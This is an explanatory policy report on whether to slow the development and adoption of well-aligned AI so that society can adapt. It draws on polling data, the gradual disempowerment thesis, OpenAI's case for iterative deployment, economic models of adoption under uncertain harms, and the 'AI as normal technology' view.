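Voters can give meaningful consent to a change only if they understand it while they can still refuse it without severe disruption. Suppose a government hands decisions about disability benefits to an AI system that applies the rules faithfully. Three years later, the caseworkers have moved to other jobs. Voters could still elect an opposition party that promised to bring back human caseworkers, but recruiting and training them would take years, and claimants might wait months for a decision in the meantime. If the government had introduced the system one region at a time, voters elsewhere could have seen how it worked before losing their own caseworkers.

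Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, found that a majority held this view in a survey of 2,140 adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The possible answers were "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Pew Research Center found a majority of almost the same size when it asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

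| | AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | Pew, 17–23 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast or too quickly | 64% | 63% |
| About right | 27% | 19% |
| Too slow or too slowly | 8% | 2% |
| Not sure | none reported | 16% |

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, and 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, so the majority does not depend on one pollster's wording.

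These results show that most people have not agreed to the current pace, which matters in a democracy whatever their reasons, but they do not show how many would want to slow *well-aligned* AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. People worried about jobs would still have a reason to slow systems that their operators can always stop, while people worried only about control would not.

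The questions in both polls were also about the development of AI, not about how quickly employers or hospitals should adopt existing systems. People can dislike the pace of development and still use the products. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. The questions about pace also didn't mention the downsides of slowing. A Fox News poll in December 2025 did include one possible downside. Voters had to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten still chose careful development. They might have answered differently if the downside had been a delayed medical treatment.

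None of these questions covered how the extra time should be used, and Americans do not seem to expect much from their government. Gottfried and colleagues report that 67% have little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Fox News found voters split over whether the industry, the states or Congress should oversee AI. The polls therefore show strong support for slowing down but widespread doubt about premise 2, that institutions would use the time well.

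### Losses that nobody can undo

A government can eventually appoint more judges or rehire caseworkers, but the political case for delay is much stronger if some losses are permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one year with well-aligned AI is worth one unit, so a one-year delay loses one unit. Suppose also that if the transition goes badly, a small group holds power for 500 years and a fifth of each year's value is lost, 100 units in total. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of this outcome by more than one percentage point.

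The same calculation can count against delay. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that a moratorium could increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. If a delay increased the risk of permanent loss on balance, it would be a mistake even if it had no other drawbacks. With stakes this large, the answer depends on small changes in probabilities that nobody can measure.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could permanently lose influence without a coup or a disobedient machine. It starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because firms and governments need their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending, funded largely by wages, is about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work instead,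 firms will need employees less, and people will have less money to influence what firms produce. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions may also lose business to firms that don't.

Governments need their citizens too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged states to educate their people and extend political rights, including in South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies after two generations. They contrast this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that does not rely on taxing its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and can use its other income to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

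Good alignment could make this worse. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the population too badly risks losing their loyalty because they come from that population. A security force of obedient machines would remove both limits. Ordinary people might also gradually lose influence over ministries and companies, even as a ministry's AI drafted exactly the regulations that officials asked for and a company's AI cut costs just as its managers wanted.

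This also complicates the idea of supporting displaced workers through transfers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state gains economic leverage over people who live on its payments instead of paying taxes to it. Solving the economic problem this way makes people more dependent on the government's goodwill while the government comes to need them less.

The argument relies heavily on comparisons with the past, and some of them count against it. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. A supporter of the argument could reply that governments abide by election results only because the officials and soldiers they would need in order to ignore them are citizens too. Norway is another difficult case, since it has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, though it still taxes its workers. It was already a democracy when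 it found oil, however, which suggests that strong institutions may survive if they come first. If so, there is some reason to delay AI until they are in place.

Slowing AI would not solve the problem by itself, because the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is already gradual and could have the same outcome if it were slower. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A slowdown would make that assumption false, but only while the slowdown lasted.

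Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence, such as mandatory human oversight or a ban on AI systems owning assets, to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that do not. To make use of the time the limits provide, researchers would have to measure how much influence people are losing, and governments would have to develop faster and more representative democratic processes. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence altogether.

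### One delay for many problems

In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, Dickens (2026) lists gradual disempowerment as one of eight problems that would remain after alignment. The others include misuse, permanent mass unemployment, AI-enabled coups, the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, and mistakes about what is morally right. Dickens argues that leaving even one of them unsolved could be catastrophic, so solving only one achieves little. A global moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give more time to work on all of them.

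Suppose each of the eight problems has an 80% chance of being solved in time, independently of the rest. The chance of solving all eight is 17%. Guaranteeing a solution to one of them would raise this to 21%, but a pause that increased the chance for each problem from 80% to 90% would raise it to 43%. The pause would help less if the problems are linked, as they probably are, since a government able to prevent a coup may also be good at preventing misuse. If the link were so strong that either all eight would be solved or none would, the overall chance would start at 80%, and the pause would add ten percentage points instead of 26.

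Dickens is less certain than the essay's title suggests. Dickens concedes that a coordinated global pause would be difficult to achieve and that campaigning for one may not be the most cost-effective option, but sees no clearly better alternative. The proposal is also about developing superintelligence, so it would do little for courts and benefits offices struggling with existing systems.

### What could be left to better AI

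Dickens thinks we can't rely on a well-aligned superintelligence to solve the remaining problems for us, whichever way developers build it. If they fix its values permanently, they have to settle the hard moral questions beforehand, because nobody can correct a mistake later. If people can still change its goals, whoever controls it first could use it to take over, and giving everyone access would help people who want to do harm. Well-aligned AI is correctable by definition, so it avoids the danger of permanent mistakes, but people could still misuse it. Requiring its operators to be legitimate does not fully remove that danger, since an elected leader might use AI to stay in office.

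In the comments on the essay, one commenter suggests a middle course. The AI would refuse to help anyone seize power, but it would accept changes to its values through a legitimate process that required several parties to agree. Society could then deal with other problems as they arose. Dickens replies that the refusal would be a permanent value too, and that nobody knows how to specify it well enough to rule out a lasting mistake. The commenter still favours a pause or a significant slowdown.

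Another commenter argues that most of these problems are one problem. An AI that fully shared a person's values would deal with unemployment, coups and animal suffering in the way that person thought best. The question would then be whose values it had, which the commenter compares to a very high-stakes version of electing the right president. More time would not settle that, because those trying to seize control would have it too. Dickens answers that power-hungry people would almost certainly win such a contest, and sees no way to prevent this except by not building superintelligence. The commenter accepts that a pause may be necessary but still thinks the difficulty is political, not philosophical. If that is right, a delay would help mainly if people used it to change the rules about who controls AI.

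William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take a more selective view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They consider a period in which AI takes over research and produces a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They agree that people can leave many tasks to later AI. Manually searching for new drugs today, for instance, may achieve little if AI will soon search much faster. But several kinds of work cannot wait:

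- **Preventing seizures of power.** A group could take over a country with AI that is well short of superintelligence. It would then control the later systems that might otherwise have helped to restore the balance.
- **Setting precedents.** Countries are now forming norms on autonomous weapons, and may agree new rules on outer space by around 2027. The last major space agreement has lasted almost 60 years.
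- **Starting slow processes.** Treaties take years to negotiate, political leaders serve for years, and the people making decisions need time to learn, however good their AI advisers are.
- **Making deals before anyone knows who will win.** The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

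Only some of this supports slowing AI. Most of it is a reason for governments to start work immediately, which they could do at any pace of development. The last item supports slowing most strongly, because a delay gives the rivals longer to reach a deal, but only if it starts before one side has pulled far ahead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend some slowing. A country with a large lead could slow down during the period of fastest change, and mandatory testing before release would also lower the peak rate of progress. Their third suggestion is to speed up some progress now. If developers find improvements in AI software earlier, fewer will be left to arrive all at once later, and the change will be spread over a longer period. Someone who wants a gradual transition could therefore favour faster development in the short term.

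One participant in the discussion of Dickens's essay also thinks timing is crucial, and would slow down when AI can greatly accelerate work on the solutions. If AI made researchers and officials ten times as productive, a one-year delay then would allow as much work as ten years today. Another participant argues for pausing now, either instead of or in addition to pausing later. The productivity argument is weaker for processes that AI cannot speed up much, such as treaty negotiations and elections. Slowing down later also requires governments to be able to slow AI by then, and they would need to set up the necessary agencies and agreements years beforehand.

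## The reply that societies adapt by using the technology

The arguments for slowing AI depend on people being able to prepare for a technology before it reaches them. Some critics think people learn what a technology does only by using it. They expect that a five-year delay would leave everyone about as unprepared as before and facing a larger change when it ended.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the best-known holder of this view and uses it to defend iterative deployment. It earns money from early release, which is a reason to check the argument carefully, but the argument could still be correct.

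### Two routes to gradual change

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) is better than a sudden one, because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Most people who want to slow AI would agree. But OpenAI concluded that it should release a series of increasingly powerful systems. It argued that planning without real-world experience would not work, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and that it was better to make mistakes and correct them while the stakes were fairly low.

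Both sides therefore want gradual change but disagree about whether early release or delay produces it. Suppose the accounting system takes ten years to build. The developer could sell a version that keeps books in year three, one that also files tax returns in year six, and the full system in year ten. Or it could sell nothing until year ten, then supply another tenth of firms each year. Under the first plan, the system's abilities grow in stages, and every accountant gets some practice with weak versions. The second plan spreads the full system gradually, so most of the profession can watch what happens to a few firms. A developer could also combine the two. Neither side wants the full system to reach everyone at once in year ten with no earlier versions.

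The first plan works only if the steps are small. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* acknowledges this. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it treated its early systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to need. It now expects a continuous series of more useful systems, in which people prepare for the next one by learning from the current one. In that case, it argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If progress did come in a leap, experience with earlier systems would help much less. For example, an accountant who had used bookkeeping software for three years would not have learned much about living with software that does an accountant's whole job.

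OpenAI has since said more about what should happen if the steps become too large. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes two possible futures. In one, AI spreads like earlier technologies and people adapt in the usual way, so systems at about the present level should "diffuse everywhere" with little extra regulation. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything before it, and typical regulation can't do much to help. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says the one critical difference between AI and earlier technologies is speed, and notes that people took millennia to become resilient to fire.

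The company has also accepted that slowing may be necessary. In 2023 it wrote that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt, even if the technical problem of alignment did not require it. This is an argument for slowing well-aligned AI, although people usually cite the statement for the opposite view. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when developers will need to solve serious societal problems before going further. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development so that "societal resilience" can keep pace.

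OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. His main reason is that no company has made enough progress on alignment and monitoring. That reason would not apply if AI were well aligned, but the earlier statements about societal problems and resilience still would.

### What people can learn only from use

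Early release has the advantage of revealing harms nobody predicted. Shah and Levy found a rise in lawsuits filed without lawyers in the US federal courts. A laboratory test of a legal chatbot could not have shown this rise, because it came from thousands of people separately deciding to sue. Effects on jobs are also hard to predict. OpenAI notes in its 2025 recommendations that AI's strengths and weaknesses are very unlike a person's, so the tasks people find difficult are a poor guide to which jobs AI will change.

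Using a technology can also create demand for laws about it. A legislature has little reason to spend time on a product that voters have never encountered, and would have trouble writing good rules for it. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests around it. Legislators would have struggled to write a good traffic code before people drove cars. But people can be harmed while a society learns from use, and many died in cars before seatbelts became standard.

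OpenAI's change of mind is a small example of experience affecting the demand for law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced the company's support for four California bills, some of which it had not endorsed before a recent jump in AI's capabilities. One would require safeguards for children who use companion chatbots, a product already on the market. Another would make gene-synthesis companies screen their orders, to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack. Legislators wrote the gene-synthesis bill without waiting for such an attack, so at least some adaptation can happen before the harm does. Lehane also warns that AI's capabilities may outpace the institutions that govern them.

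Finally, people learn to work with a technology by using it. OpenAI (2026), in its public policy agenda, supports programmes that give small businesses AI tools and hands-on training, and regional centres that connect employers with unions and colleges. An accountant who has checked the system's tax returns for three years will have a good idea which ones still need human review. But this kind of learning mostly helps people who keep their jobs. Someone whose firm no longer needs accountants has to learn a different occupation, where experience with accounting software will not help much.

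The same agenda makes an exception for schools, where OpenAI wants educators to set the pace of adoption, presumably because teachers know what their pupils can cope with. Much the same is true of judges and benefits officials, so it is unclear why the exception should apply only to schools.

All these benefits come from information or practice, and people still have to act on what they learn. Courts may know about the extra lawsuits, for example, and still not have enough judges to hear them. Early release is therefore a better answer to people who think society needs time to understand AI than to people who think it needs time to pass laws, train staff and find new jobs.

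### What builds up during a delay

Early release may also prevent a capability overhang. Suppose AI's ability rises by ten points a year on some scale. If a developer releases a new system every year, users face ten-point steps, but if it keeps developing and releases nothing for five years, they face a single fifty-point step. The delay gives the public five more years to prepare, but for a system few people outside the company have seen.

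Halting development as well would avoid this if the halt stopped progress. If companies could not train stronger models but chips and training methods kept improving, the first model after the halt might be far stronger than the last one before it, and people would have had no practice with systems in between. Supporters can reply that a well-designed pause would cover chips and methods too, and that people could keep using and learning from the systems already on sale.

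A slowdown would still leave society plenty to learn from existing models. In an interview that Reed summarises on the Effective Altruism Forum, the guest describes a large "product overhang", meaning that current models are so far from full adoption that society could spend years learning to use them better even if all training of new models stopped. OpenAI made a similar point in its 2025 recommendations, three years after ChatGPT came out, when it called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense".

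This weakens OpenAI's argument in one respect, because steady releases do not guarantee steady adoption. One kind of overhang comes from systems that a company has built but not released, and another comes from released systems that few people use. Iterative deployment closes only the first. The second can be large even when a company releases everything it builds, and it can close suddenly. OpenAI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen about fortyfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $400 to automate this year would cost $10 next year, and firms that had ignored an existing system might all adopt it within a few months.

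The product overhang also makes it easier to combine the two sides' proposals. If people can learn for years from existing systems, a government could slow the development of new ones while encouraging the use of those already available. Society would still learn from using AI, though it would learn less about the stronger systems.

### Whether early release speeds up the next system

Releasing a system helps to pay for its successor, which is a difficulty for iterative deployment. OpenAI describes this as a strength of its business. *When progress requires pacing*, an OpenAI newsletter from August 2026, describes a "flywheel" in which broad access brings in users and new lines of business, the more varied business supports more spending on computing power and research, and that spending leads to more capable AI. Early release may make each advance smaller, but it also makes the next one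 arrive sooner.

Suppose courts, schools and employers need 18 months to adjust to each new generation of AI. If generations arrive every two years, they can finish adjusting to one before the next appears. If revenue from early release shortens the interval to one year, they fall six months further behind with each generation, and by the sixth they are three years behind. They have had more practice than slower releases would have given them, but they are less well adapted to the systems in use.

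It is hard to tell how much release speeds up development. Altman writes in *Our principles* that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, which suggests that investors have paid for much of it. But those investors presumably expect customers' spending to repay them, and a company that never released anything would have trouble raising the money. If one developer held back, its rivals could continue, so the effect on overall progress might be small. But a successful product also encourages rivals to invest more. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment that could make it change its plans.

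A developer can partly separate release from development, as OpenAI did that August. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold, while its products stayed on sale. OpenAI did this to improve safeguards, not to let society adapt, and two weeks is much too short for a court or a school to respond. But the pause shows that people can keep learning from existing systems while a company slows work on the next ones. If governments could make all the leading companies do this for longer, society would keep the benefits of iterative deployment without letting it set the pace of progress.

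### If time is enough to reveal the harm

Economists have modeled the disagreement about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

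A sector should switch to the new technology once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)]

The terms mean the following:

- αQₙ − Qₒ is the extra output this year. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector.
- μλη is roughly the chance that the sector gets stuck with a harmful technology this year. Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.
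- The bracket is the cost of being stuck forever. The sector loses the output of the old technology, and suffers damage δ that exceeds what the new one produces. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rate g converts a growing yearly loss into a single sum today.

At any moment, therefore, sectors where a disaster would do less damage than some threshold should use the technology, and the others should wait. The threshold rises as society becomes more confident that no disaster is coming and as the new technology improves relative to the old one.

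In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and the discount rate is 4%.

After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen to about 8%, and the new technology produces $113 for every $100 from the old one, a gain of $13 a year. The chance of getting stuck that year is about 0.21%. In a sector where the damage would be 1.1 times output, being stuck would cost about $5,800, so the expected loss is $12 and the sector should switch. In a sector where the damage would be twice output, being stuck would cost about $13,000, so the expected loss is $27 and the sector should wait.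 By year 40, the yearly gain has risen to $27 and the more dangerous sector's expected loss has fallen to $12, so it should switch too.

Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a technology that improves by 3.8% a year. Their formula gives these shares of sectors that should be using each technology, assuming no disaster has happened yet:

| Year | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
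|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 77% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

In both cases adoption should start slowly and then accelerate. The better technology should start spreading earlier, in about year 9 instead of year 18, because it overtakes the old one sooner, but it should take longer to spread. The damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so being stuck with a technology that improves quickly is much worse. At 2.6% growth, each dollar of yearly net damage costs $71 in today's money, and at 3.8% it costs $500. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because more of the technology's total benefit lies far in the future.

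If this applied to AI, rapid progress would be a reason for more caution even if every system were well aligned. But the result holds only if the damage exceeds the benefit in the affected sectors. If AI remained worth using after the harm became known, faster progress could instead be a reason to adopt it sooner. The effect also looks especially strong at 3.8% because that is so close to the 4% discount rate. At 4%, the formula would delay adoption forever, which is implausible as advice.

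The dates in the table are even more sensitive to how long a disaster takes to appear. If it took two years on average instead of 20, every sector should adopt the slower-improving technology within about 12 years, instead of about 43 under the original figures. The model therefore gives a reason to phase in AI, but the length of the phase-in depends mostly on this delay, which nobody has measured.

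### Which social harms fit the model

Acemoglu and Lensman write mainly about misuse, but their list of possible damages also includes mass unemployment and disinformation that harms democracy. Their model applies when the harm is uncertain, hard to reverse and worse when the technology is more capable. The benefits office fits well, because the government could not quickly bring back human caseworkers if the AI system treated claimants badly. Schools may fit too, since Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that removing language models from secondary education could be impossible even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

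Job loss fits the model less well, because a sector suffers the same damage whether other sectors adopted the technology slowly or all at once. The model has no queue for new jobs, so Acemoglu and Lensman add a reason for gradual adoption but do not confirm the one in the labour-market models.

The model's assumption that a lack of observed harm is evidence of safety is also doubtful for social harms. A cyberattack is easy to notice, but in Liu's warehouse example, workers can lose hours and bargaining power while the employment figures stay the same. If harms can go unseen, ten years without observed harm are weaker evidence of safety than in the model. A government that wanted to learn by waiting would have to pay for better measurement.

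For almost any kind of social harm, a firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. The sectors that should adopt it last may also adopt it first. A social media company, for instance, might adopt AI early because it profits from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning the technology in only the most dangerous sectors can work better than leaving adoption entirely to the market.

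### If only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their central assumption may be wrong and that early adoption may help society learn. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) works out what changes if early adoption does help. Gans contrasts "lab learning", which happens without adoption, with learning by doing. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of potential users who have the technology, so society learns nothing if nobody uses it.

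As an invented example, suppose a new AI system would bring benefits of $10 billion a year and has a 40% chance of also causing $30 billion of damage a year. The example covers only two years and ignores discounting. Releasing the system to everyone would produce an expected loss of $2 billion in the first year ($10 billion minus 40% of $30 billion), so a regulator who had no way to learn whether the system causes the damage would never release it.

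But releasing the system to everyone shows for certain whether it is harmful, and the regulator withdraws it if it is. There is a 60% chance that it is not harmful, in which case the second year brings $10 billion. That adds $6 billion in expectation, for a total expected gain of $4 billion. Even a pessimistic regulator should therefore release the system immediately, because the information is worth more than the expected loss in the first year.

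Now suppose that the regulator cannot withdraw the system. The second year then has a 40% chance of bringing a net loss of $20 billion, which lowers the expected total from a gain of $4 billion to a loss of $4 billion. The table compares this policy with some alternatives. In each case, the regulator releases the system to everyone in the second year if the evidence by then makes that worthwhile.

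| First-year policy | Expected result if release is reversible | Expected result if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +$4.0 billion | −$4.0 billion |
| Release to a tenth of users, with a 10% chance of revealing a real harm | −$0.2 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Release to a tenth of users, with a 90% chance of revealing a real harm | +$5.0 billion | +$4.3 billion |
| No release, and tests with a 50% chance of revealing a real harm | +$2.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |
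| No release, and tests with a 90% chance of revealing a real harm | +$5.2 billion | +$5.2 billion |

The second row uses Gans's assumption about learning, under which a small trial reveals too little to be useful, so the choice in the reversible case is between releasing to everyone and not releasing at all. The third row drops that assumption. If a small trial can reveal most harms, it is better than full release in both columns. Waiting for good tests is better still, but with these numbers the tests need more than a 75% chance of revealing a real harm to be better than a full release that the regulator could reverse.

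Gans finds that when release is irreversible and people learn only from use, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder. Learning from use can therefore be a reason to go slower. With the same benefits and damage but a 30% chance of harm, a regulator who could learn nothing would release the system to everyone, while one who learns from use should start with about 58% of users. If the chance of harm is 35%, the first regulator would not release it at all, but the second should start with about 46% of users.

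Gans thinks that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves much the same inside and outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials often do, but are less reliable when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. Conversely, a test in schools might show that AI makes it harder to assess pupils and reduces their motivation, but miss the personal tuition that becomes available once teachers have reorganised their courses around it.

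### When to release and when to wait

In both models, it matters whether a society can reverse its decision. A firm that dislikes its accounting system can cancel the subscription, at least while there are still accountants to hire. The benefits office would find it much harder to go back. But reversibility depends partly on policy. A government could keep some offices running with human caseworkers, who could train replacements if the AI system failed. That would cost money every year, but it might allow a faster introduction everywhere else. Gans similarly suggests that public funding could keep several AI designs in development, so that regulators could switch if the dominant one proved harmful.

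The case for immediate full release also weakens if people can learn enough from a small trial. That depends on whether the harm would appear where the trial takes place. If an AI system wrongly refuses disability benefits, a trial in one region will probably show it. If the danger is that too many accountants will look for new jobs at once, a trial in one region may not reveal it, because those who lose their jobs can find work in the next region. A small trial also wouldn't show what happens when two companies keep the books of an entire economy. These large-scale harms are difficult to reverse, so a full release isn't a good way to learn about them either. Governments may have to rely on forecasts and prepare remedies before they know whether they will need them.

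Even when people learn from using a technology, new releases can arrive faster than anyone can respond to the last one. To check whether this is happening, a government would have to compare the time between releases with the time needed to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. Neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman include the last two stages. In both models, a regulator who discovers a harm can act immediately wherever the technology is reversible. In the courts, fixing a problem could take many years after it is discovered.

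A fixed timetable cannot adjust to how much people learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a result by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, who find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. Such a limit would suit a regulator who does not know whether Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman are closer to the truth. The benefits office could introduce the system in one region and extend it to the next only when officials had dealt with the problems found in the first. If there were few problems, the whole country could have the system within a year or two. If officials left the problems unsolved, however, the rollout would stop, and claimants elsewhere would keep waiting for whatever the system does well.

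## The view that organisations already set the pace

A government that planned to spread the adoption of the accounting system over ten years might find that firms would have taken fifteen anyway. Each firm has to move its records, retrain its staff, satisfy its auditors and decide who answers for mistakes. If most organisations are this slow, premise 1 matters little, because the fast change that a slowdown is meant to prevent would not happen.

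Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over several decades. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving, but they think society will feel the effects only as fast as people and organisations can change.

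### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from AI research to economic change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, along with the changes to firms, norms and laws that it requires.

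Invention can be very fast, and the argument would hold even if invention had no speed limit. Innovation is slower when developers need experience from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered its games in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, since better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took over two decades because larger trials put more people at risk. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process of learning from experience in each industry or even each firm.

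Adoption takes time even if everyone can get a product on the same day, because people have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Diffusion is slower still. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factories gained much from it only after owners rebuilt them around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

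### Evidence from high-stakes work

The limits are tightest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a list of about 50 ways organisations make decisions about individuals by predicting things such as who might commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and almost none involve modern AI methods.

One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that was in the test data but came too late to help with a real patient. Further delay comes from regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's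 supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

*Well-aligned* AI may spread faster than this evidence suggests. Hospitals had good reason to distrust the sepsis tool because it did not do what they wanted, and they would have less reason to hold back from a tool that reliably did. They would still need a trial to find out whether a tool was reliable, and success with one tool would not prove that the next was good too. Alignment would therefore shorten some of these delays but not remove them.

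### Why a deliberate slowdown might add little

Suppose one accounting firm in fifteen adopts a new AI system each year. A law that allowed at most one in ten to adopt it each year would not stop any firm. Delaying the next version by two years would also make little difference to a firm that was still working out how to use the current one. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the pace of research has little direct effect on either.

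But the delays give time mainly to the organisation adopting AI. A firm might spend six years preparing to automate its accounts and then dismiss all its accountants in the same month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do the same with AI, years of slow adoption could end with many people looking for work at once during a recession.

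The delays also do not protect people from other people's use of AI. The federal courts, for example, have to deal with chatbot-assisted lawsuits whether or not they have adopted AI themselves.

### The position in November 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July, Narayanan (2026) said his and Kapoor's framework would hold "unless and until" there was a sharp break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

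In November they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, STABL. Their essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that limit its effects. Many AI executives take only AI's power seriously. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same group, because those critics rely mainly on slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. Other people take only the bottlenecks seriously and want AI to fit existing professions and institutions, while STABL's founders take both seriously.

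They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time" to shape a technology's effects. But they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also want serious reform of institutions, which they consider an important source of stability.

Their example is medicine. Some people predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the bottleneck but think the sceptics should also ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations or changing how regulators work.

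Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven years to test. If AI made discovery instant, the total would fall from ten years to seven. Halving the testing time as well would reduce it to three and a half, so reforming the trials would save more time than the AI did.

This kind of reform also weakens the argument that a slowdown is unnecessary, because AI will spread faster with fewer bottlenecks. Reformers would have to distinguish delays that protect people, such as a trial that reveals a dangerous side effect, from those that only waste time, such as six months in which an application sits unread. In accounting, running the old and new systems side by side for a year might reveal errors that a year spent waiting for a software contract would not.

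### The same premise as a reason to slow development

Slow adoption can also be a reason to slow AI, according to one argument from 2023. On this view, the economy needs five to ten years to absorb a system like the first version of ChatGPT, because degrees, employment contracts, elections and large public projects all take years. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 only a few months after that first version. If firms were going to spend years adjusting to the first system anyway, OpenAI could have waited until 2028–2033 to release GPT-4, and society would have lost nothing. The proposal was to cap growth in the computing used to train the largest models at 58% a year, which would have delayed GPT-4's release until March 2029.

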